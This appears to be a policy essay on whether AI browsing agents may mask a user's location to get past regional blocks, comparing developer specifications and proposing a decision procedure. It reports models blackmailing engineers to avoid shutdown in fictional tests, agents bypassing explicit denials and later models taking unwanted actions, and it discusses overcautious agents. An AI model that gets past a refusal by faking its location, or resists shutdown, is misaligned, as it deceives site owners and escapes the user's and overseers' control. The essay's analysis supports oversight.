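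The researchers found that telling models they were in a test made no significant difference, although a model that recognises a test might be expected to behave better. Telling them what the test was for shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was true and in the other when it was false. A model that believes a test measures how hard it tries may treat a warning as another obstacle to overcome.

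The tests are still useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models that scored better in the tests also tended to behave better in real use. If the same holds for regional blocks, a laboratory test would overstate how often customers' agents mask their location but would still identify the worst models. It may not hold, because blocks in real use often come without a warning, and an agent whose page fails to load has less reason to stop than one that reads a notice.

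### What OpenAI's Model Spec implies

A developer specification is a document in which an AI company states how its models should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec and Anthropic's is Claude's constitution. Neither the December 2025 version of the Model Spec nor the constitution published in January 2026 has a rule on VPNs, exit addresses or regional blocks. Their more general rules imply what an agent should do when it meets a regional block.

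Under the Model Spec, an agent doing long or independent work should stay within a scope of autonomy agreed with the people it works for. The scope covers which intermediate goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. The agent should also keep side effects small, be open about them and check before doing anything costly.

A user who asks for the cheapest subscription has not agreed to let her agent appear to be in India. She could lose her account as a result, a side effect she would want to know about in advance. On this reading, an agent that is blocked should pause and explain the choice to her.

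If she replies that she understands the risk and wants the Indian price anyway, the Model Spec gives less guidance. Its rule against illegal actions would stop the agent from making a trade that violates sanctions or placing an illegal bet. Buying a subscription against YouTube's terms is mainly a breach of contract, so that rule may not apply unless the false details amount to fraud. The honesty rules, which are mostly about not misleading the user, require the agent to tell her what it did but are less clear about whether it may mislead YouTube for her.

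OpenAI also accepts that its rule on the law will need to develop as people use its models in countries whose laws conflict with human rights such as free expression. For now, it is unclear whether an agent should help the student in Tehran if she asks it to open a news site that her government blocks.

### Where Claude's constitution is stricter

Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to avoid lying to or actively deceiving anyone, including through true statements that create a false impression. Its standards for a good professional also include refusing to deceive third parties on a client's behalf. An agent that uses an Indian exit address to get the Indian price deliberately gives the seller a false impression of the user's location, so the user's consent wouldn't be enough to justify it.

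The constitution's standard about third parties covers deception in general, so it can apply to an exit address even though the address states nothing and the honesty rules concern sincere statements. It would make little sense to forbid Claude to type a false country while letting it fake one through a proxy. The man in Munich could still have Claude research his illness through a VPN, because he isn't trying to make the website believe anything about his country. The rule is harder to apply if a user has turned on a foreign VPN herself and Claude only browses through it. Claude has done nothing to create the false impression, but it would be helping her profit from it if it bought something at the foreign price.

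The constitution also covers obstacles in long tasks, such as a denied permission or a confirmation step that causes delay. Claude should be wary of reasoning its way to the conclusion that a boundary doesn't apply. It may report that it can't see how to do the task as specified, which Anthropic prefers to getting around a safeguard.

This guidance suits regional blocks because an agent can easily find excuses to bypass them. It might decide that the notice is meant for bots, or that a user who once lived in Canada still counts as Canadian. Mythos 5 worked around fees despite this guidance, so a written rule doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it.

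Both companies also tell their models to treat text on a webpage as information, not as an order. This protects users from websites that hide instructions for agents in their pages. An agent therefore isn't bound by instructions on a page, whether to stop or to reconnect through another country. But a refusal page is still good evidence of what the site's owner wants, and the agent should take it into account.

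### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. THE Journal, an education-technology publication, reported that month that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

This principle would be the strictest of the three on location masking if it were applied to websites. Once a site refused the agent because of its country, the agent would have to end the task, regardless of what the user said or who set the block. It wouldn't need to work out whether the refusal was due to a law or a business decision, which it often can't do.

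A rule this simple can also stop an agent from correcting a mistake. Suppose a German shop refuses the cloud agent of the woman in Berlin because the agent's browser runs in Virginia. Switching to a German exit address would show the shop the right country, but the agent would still have got past a refusal by changing its route. A strict reading of the rule would forbid the switch, though a more sensible one would allow it, since the shop's restriction is about where customers are and she is in Germany.

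The principle may not cover a foreign shop's block if it applies only to the rules that Microsoft and its customers set for the model. Microsoft plans to use a revised version to guide its development work from 2027. It has not yet used the draft in training, so no model's behaviour can show how the principle works in practice.

All three documents discourage an agent from changing its apparent country on its own initiative and hiding this from the user. They differ most when the user in Chicago asks for the switch. The Model Spec might allow it if the purchase is lawful, the constitution suggests the agent should refuse, and Microsoft's draft would have the agent stop once the site turned it away. How an agent responds to the same block could therefore depend on which company trained it, and neither the user nor the shop is likely to know these rules in detail.

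In its pre-release evaluations of GPT-6.2, OpenAI tests whether agents bypass explicit denials and whether they conceal or misrepresent the obstacles that stopped them. A page stating that a service is closed to the user's country is an explicit denial, so a developer could add regional blocks to such a test without writing a new rule.

### Training a model to follow the rules

A specification changes what an agent does only if training gets the model to act on it. In 2025, Anthropic published experiments in which models from several developers behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, describes later work on preventing this. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, part of the problem was that training on ordinary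 chats had not been enough for agents that use tools.

The researchers compared several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits of the model's behaviour. Training the model to advise people facing their own ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although giving such advice was very different from the test. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well also helped.

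This suggests that a developer shouldn't rely on thousands of examples in which an agent reads a country notice and stops. The model might learn to recognise the notice but still switch country when a site blocks it with a timeout or requires the user's country of residence. Training on why a service may refuse visitors, and why misleading it is wrong, might carry over to blocks unlike the examples.

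It is uncertain how far the finding applies to regional blocks. Blackmail is obviously a moral matter, but a page that won't load looks like a technical fault. A model that has learned good values can still fail to apply them, because nothing about the failed page suggests that choosing an exit country could deceive anyone. Training would also have to teach agents to recognise when a failed page is a refusal.

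The October incidents are another reason for caution. Anthropic had been improving its safety training since Claude 4, yet Haiku 4.5, Mythos 5 and other later models still took unwanted actions. The company is now extending its alignment training beyond coding to web search and computer use, which suggests that good behaviour in coding tasks does not reliably carry over to browsing.

Anthropic also acknowledges that alignment training alone may not be enough, The Tribune reports, and combines it with monitoring and restricted access. Operators can easily restrict the exit country this way, because software outside the model can control it. For example, the proxies in AWS's cloud browser can't change during a session, so an agent confined to that browser can't respond to a refusal by switching countries, however persistent its training has made it. It could still type a false country into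 a form, so the operator would have to prevent that separately.

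## What an agent should do when a task needs another location

An agent that meets a regional block has five options:

- stop and tell the user what it couldn't do
- ask the user how to proceed
- use an open alternative, such as the site's own country menu, an official data feed, a local seller or a licensed source
- restore the user's location, if the service has inferred the wrong one
- mask the user's location

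Open alternatives are worth trying before masking location because they often work just as well. A company that needs foreign prices every day may be able to get a feed from the seller. If a user wants a film, the agent can look for the company that holds the rights in her country. If there is no such company, or if the local seller of a product charges more, the agent should tell her and let her decide whether she still wants the film or product.

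### Six questions, in order

An agent could choose among these options by working through six questions and stopping as soon as an answer rules masking out.

1. Is the apparent location wrong for this user? If so, the operator should restore it and let the agent try once more. If the service then lets the agent in, the problem is solved.
2. What does the block seem to protect? If it enforces sanctions, an age check or the rules on gambling or trading, the agent stops. If it is a security measure, the agent uses only a way in that the service has approved. If the agent can't tell, it asks the user, and stops if she doesn't know either.
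3. Is the user entitled to the thing where she is? If not, the agent looks for an alternative there.
4. Would the agent have to state something false? A false address, country or declaration rules out masking even for a user who is entitled to the service.
5. Who bears the loss if something goes wrong? If anyone but the user would lose something they have a right to keep, the agent stops.
6. Has the user knowingly authorised it? She needs to know why the service refused the agent, which country the agent would appear to be in and what she could lose. If she agrees, the agent can mask her location for that task and tell her afterwards what it did.

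An agent should first check its apparent location, because many errors start with its own connection. In tests for *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), ChatGPT Agent always reached the researchers' websites from Cloudflare addresses in the EU, while Browser Use and Skyvern connected through residential proxies in the United States. Depending on the product, a user in Chicago could therefore appear to be in Europe, or a user in Berlin could appear to be in an American home.

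Restoring the location doesn't always work. Fingerprint's *Geo-restricted content bypass* advises streaming companies to treat a hosting company's address as a much stronger sign of deliberate evasion than a consumer VPN. A cloud agent in Frankfurt could therefore have an address in the right country and still look like it is evading the block, in which case the user may need to open the page in her own browser.

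The agent asks for the user's consent last because consent can't make up for a wrong answer to an earlier question. If the agent asked her first, she might approve something it still shouldn't do.

A developer that makes an exception for censored news would apply it at the third question, but would still require the user to knowingly agree at the sixth.

### A traveller logging in to her bank

Suppose a user from Chicago is on holiday in Lisbon and asks an agent to pay a bill from her American bank account, but the bank refuses logins from abroad. She is entitled to use her own account, and the block mainly protects her from thieves. The agent therefore needs to find out how the bank lets customers use their accounts while they are abroad.

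Some banks recommend a VPN to customers who are abroad. Primis (2023), an American bank, told them to subscribe to one, connect to a server in the United States and log in as usual, but warned against free VPNs. A customer who follows this advice doesn't deceive the bank, because the bank told travellers to use American IP addresses.

Other banks want advance notice of a trip. CommBank's *Accessing Internet banking while you're overseas* asks customers to report their travel plans in its app. NatWest International's *I am going abroad and don't want my card to be blocked* lets customers register a trip of up to 90 days in as many as seven countries, which the bank says greatly reduces the chance of blocked card payments. Giving notice may not open a login page that blocks foreign IP addresses, but customers lose nothing by trying.

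If the bank hasn't approved VPNs, an agent that masks its location could get a customer's account frozen. A Canadian lawyer quoted in MTL Blog's *These travel habits can get your Canadian bank account frozen* says banks check whether a customer could realistically have traveled between the locations of two transactions in the time between them. Connecting through a server in a different country from the customer can interfere with these checks. If she pays for lunch in Lisbon while her agent logs in from Virginia, the bank may suspect a thief.

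In Russia, Alfa-Bank blocked a customer's cards and online banking because he had used a VPN and seemed to log in from different regions. A court held that the restrictions were unlawful, according to BlackSeaNews' *Банки начали блокировать карты за использование VPN* (Banks have begun blocking cards over VPN use), but such a ruling would come too late for a traveller who has to pay a bill the next day.

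The agent should therefore look up the bank's advice for travellers and tell her what it finds. If the advice doesn't mention VPNs, she should probably log in herself or phone the bank. If the bank asks where she is, the agent must not say she is in Chicago.

### Checking a search page in another country

A researcher in Berlin wants to know what people in Brazil see when they search for heat pumps. The search engine changes its results according to the visitor's apparent location, but no service has refused her anything.

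If a researcher asks an agent for search results as they appear in Brazil, the agent should first try the search engine's region setting. That setting may not reproduce what a visitor in Brazil sees if the engine also uses the IP address. Connecting through a VPN or proxy with a Brazilian address is then a reasonable next step, because the page is open to anyone, the agent doesn't have to state anything false, and the researcher's request names the country. The search engine will misidentify the visitor's location, but its operator loses very little.

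However, if the agent clicks on an advert, a Brazilian company may pay for a visit from someone who was never going to buy a heat pump, so the agent should not click on adverts. The search engine's terms may also restrict automated searches, and a researcher who needs thousands of them should look for an official interface or ask permission.

The agent also has to check that websites place the exit in the intended country, since many VPN companies advertise countries where they have no server. Some search pages display the visitor's inferred location. The agent should save that location, the exit's IP address and the time with each result, so that the researcher can discard results meant for visitors elsewhere.

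### A bet from a barred state

A user in California asks an agent to play at an online casino that can legally take bets only from people in New Jersey. The casino has correctly identified her location and the block enforces gambling law, so the agent should stop, even if she is willing to take the risk.

Both players and companies have lost money over bets placed from outside New Jersey. In 2019, the state ordered a Californian who had gambled from outside its borders to give up more than $90,000 from his casino accounts, according to iNFOnews. He kept $2,500. In another case, a company was fined $25,000 because a man in Nevada had faked a New Jersey location. KSL's *The costliest $29 they'll ever win* reports that the man had lost $29.

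The agent should tell the user that the casino accepts bets only from within New Jersey. It can answer questions about what is legal in California, but it shouldn't search for another market that will accept her bets, because she may have excluded herself from gambling.

### A refusal without a reason

Most of the websites that blocked visitors from Cuba gave no informative reason, so an agent will often have to decide what to do with only an error code. Sometimes it can request more information. Cloudflare now sends machine-readable errors to agents that ask for them. If a site has blocked the visitor's country, the error has the code 1009 and includes an instruction to refer the problem to someone rather than retry. Cloudflare puts legal blocks, such as those that follow a copyright complaint, in a separate category.

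An agent cannot always tell from Cloudflare's error response whether a block has a legal basis. A site owner who blocks a country because of sanctions could use an ordinary country rule, which would produce code 1009 rather than a legal category. If the owner has uploaded a custom error page, Cloudflare normally sends agents that page, whatever format they requested.

Cloudflare suggests that software receiving a 1009 error can "choose an alternate path or notify the user". The alternate path might be another source of the same information or a connection through another country. Alisauskas (2026), who writes for the scraping company Scrapfly, recommends responding to the error with a proxy in a country that the site allows. An agent that finds this advice could easily take it for routine technical help. But the proxy corrects the agent's apparent location only if the user is really in that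 country.

The agent should compare its exit country with the user's country. If they differ, the agent can reasonably try once more from the user's country despite the instruction not to retry, because the site applied its country rule to the agent's exit country instead of the user's. If they match, or the second attempt fails, the agent should tell the user the site, the time, the error code and the country it appeared to be in, and say that it doesn't know the reason.

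When a site blocks an agent, the user can try the page in her own browser. If it opens, the site was probably refusing the agent or its hosting address, not her country. An agent could learn something similar by trying one country after another until the page loaded, but it would have bypassed the block before anyone knew why the block was there.

### Three possible defaults

A developer could have agents never mask a location, mask it whenever the user asks, or mask it silently whenever doing so helps to finish the task. These defaults give different results in the four examples:

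| Task | Never mask | Mask on request | Mask silently when useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank login from abroad | Refuses even if the bank recommends a VPN | Works with some banks, but others may freeze the account | May get the account frozen without the user knowing why |
| Foreign search page | Fails if the region setting isn't good enough | Works | Works, but the researcher may not know which country the results are for |
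| Bet from a barred state | Correctly refuses | Helps to place an illegal bet | Helps to place an illegal bet, perhaps without the user knowing it is illegal |
| Unexplained refusal | Correctly reports it | Lets the user approve something that neither she nor the agent understands | Gets past a block that the law may require |

Masking a user's location without telling her is the worst of the three options because mistakes are hard to notice. She may learn that her agent switched countries only when a company closes her account, whereas if the agent refuses to mask her location, she knows at once and can complain or do the task herself.

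The best default is probably for agents never to mask a location on their own initiative, and to work through the six questions when a user asks them to mask one. Agents should be able to restore a location without being asked, although the user should be able to turn this off for privacy.

Installing a VPN for agents doesn't by itself amount to asking an agent to change its apparent location. Someone who installs one to hide her IP address hasn't agreed to let the agent appear to be in India when it buys a subscription.

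### Whether a cautious agent is less useful than a person with a VPN

A person who is refused access can turn on a VPN within a minute, so an agent that stops to ask questions can seem like a poor substitute. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* treats unhelpfulness as a real drawback, not a safe choice, and lists asking more questions than a simple task needs among the faults of an overcautious model.

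An agent is needlessly unhelpful if it refuses to use a VPN when the user's bank recommends one. Agents should also ask the user about changing location once per task, rather than on every page.

A user who turns on a VPN knows where she is, whether she has barred herself from gambling and how much she would mind losing the account. An agent that masks her location without asking is guessing at all of these. Anthropic holds uninstructed actions to a higher standard than instructed ones. It gives the example of a financial adviser, who is more to blame for moving a client's money into bad investments unprompted than for doing so on the client's instructions. If the agent stops, the user can still turn on a VPN herself, often with only a minute's delay.

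### Whether the user's instruction should settle the matter

An agent works for its user, which is a good reason not to overrule her on matters that affect only her. If she understands that her bank may freeze her account for a day and still wants to try an American server, the agent can warn her but should generally respect her choice.

The user can't accept losses on other people's behalf, such as the $25,000 that the casino's supplier paid. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect others. Telling the agent to click the box also doesn't make a false declaration true.

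Often the user hasn't told the agent to change its apparent country, as when she asks only for the cheapest subscription, so changing it relies on an assumption about her intent. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) tells models to consider which actions are sensitive to such assumptions and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate.

### Why millions of users may justify a stricter default

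A person who turns on a VPN decides only for one case, but a developer who trains an agent to do so decides for everyone who uses the agent. Anthropic asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and to choose the best response to all of them, because Claude's responses are "more like *policies* than individual choices".

Suppose 1,000 agents, each working for a different user, get the same unexplained refusal. Masking their location would save 990 of the users $5 worth of trouble each, or $4,950 in total. The other ten would each lose $1,000 to a frozen account or a fine, or $10,000 in total. A user who knows she is one of the 990 may be right to use a VPN, but agents that can't tell which users are at risk would do more harm than good by masking for all of them.

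Asking the user a short question can be better than either masking the agent's location for everyone or refusing everyone. If the question takes 50 cents' worth of each user's attention and identifies nine of the ten harmful cases, the agent can mask its location for everyone else. The net gain is $4,950 − $500 − $1,000 = $3,450, where $500 is the value of the users' attention and $1,000 is the harm from the case the question misses. These numbers are invented.

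Many blocks also work only because most people don't bother to get around them. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested 154 adult websites with two commercial VPNs and found only one that appeared to detect them. That site still accepted connections from cloud servers used as VPN exits, so an agent running in the cloud might have got through too. A teenager can already get around the sites' checks with a VPN, but has to think of using one. If a popular agent did it automatically, the checks would stop almost nobody.

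Website owners would probably respond, perhaps by demanding identity documents or refusing every known VPN address. Much of the burden would fall on honest travellers and people who want privacy. Pattison and colleagues already describe a technical arms race between websites and the companies that supply agents. Better tools have made it easier for users to send agents to restricted sites, and for bad actors to pose as those users through residential proxies. If websites learn that one company's agents fake their countries, they have reason to distrust all of that company's users, including the woman in Berlin whose agent only restored her real location.

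A model that behaves the same way for everyone also repeats its mistakes. If it misreads a sanctions notice, it may break the rules for every user who encounters that notice, whereas a person who misreads it breaks them once. But a developer who discovers the model's mistake can correct it for all users at once, which no one can do for millions of people with VPNs.

The number of people who use agents can be a reason to help with a VPN as well as a reason to refuse. Hiding a user's IP address without changing their apparent country harms hardly anyone, however many people do it, and a rule that stopped all agents from using VPNs would take that privacy from millions of users. An agent that refused to help anyone read censored news would also do more damage as more people relied on it.

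### What businesses should set and record

A business that deploys agents can settle much of this before they start work. OpenAI expects agents to fill in details on their own while "carefully controlling real-world side effects", but an exit country is a detail that the business can choose for them. It should decide:

- how it learns the user's country, preferably by asking her
- which exit country the agent uses by default, and who can approve another
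- which services the agent must never reach with a masked location, such as betting sites and exchanges
- whether the agent may give an address or country of residence, and where it gets those details
- who receives a refusal that the agent can't resolve

Software outside the model should enforce the exit country, so the agent can't change it after a refusal. The business could permit exceptions for particular jobs, such as a weekly check of its own adverts in Brazil. If the business buys residential IP addresses, it needs to know how the supplier recruits households.

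For each refusal, the business should record the website, the time, the error and the request number that Cloudflare and similar companies supply. It should also record the user's country, the agent's exit country, what the agent did next and any statement it made about location. If the user authorised masking, the record should include what the agent told them beforehand. Without the user's country, a reviewer could not tell whether a German exit address restored the user's real location or masked it.

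Somebody has to read these records, because a company can get into trouble for holding location data and not using it, as BitGo's sanctions settlement shows. An automatic alert could flag every case in which an agent was refused in one country and reached the same site from another a few minutes later. The records are also sensitive, particularly for people who live under censorship, so the business should normally store the country instead of an exact position and delete the records when they are no longer needed.

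Businesses should also publish how their agents connect to websites. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that 16 had no clear statement of how they access the web or treat signals such as robots.txt. Only seven had published stable identifying text and IP address ranges that websites could check. If a shop could look up which countries an agent's traffic usually comes from, it would know when to ask where the customer is instead of relying on the IP address.
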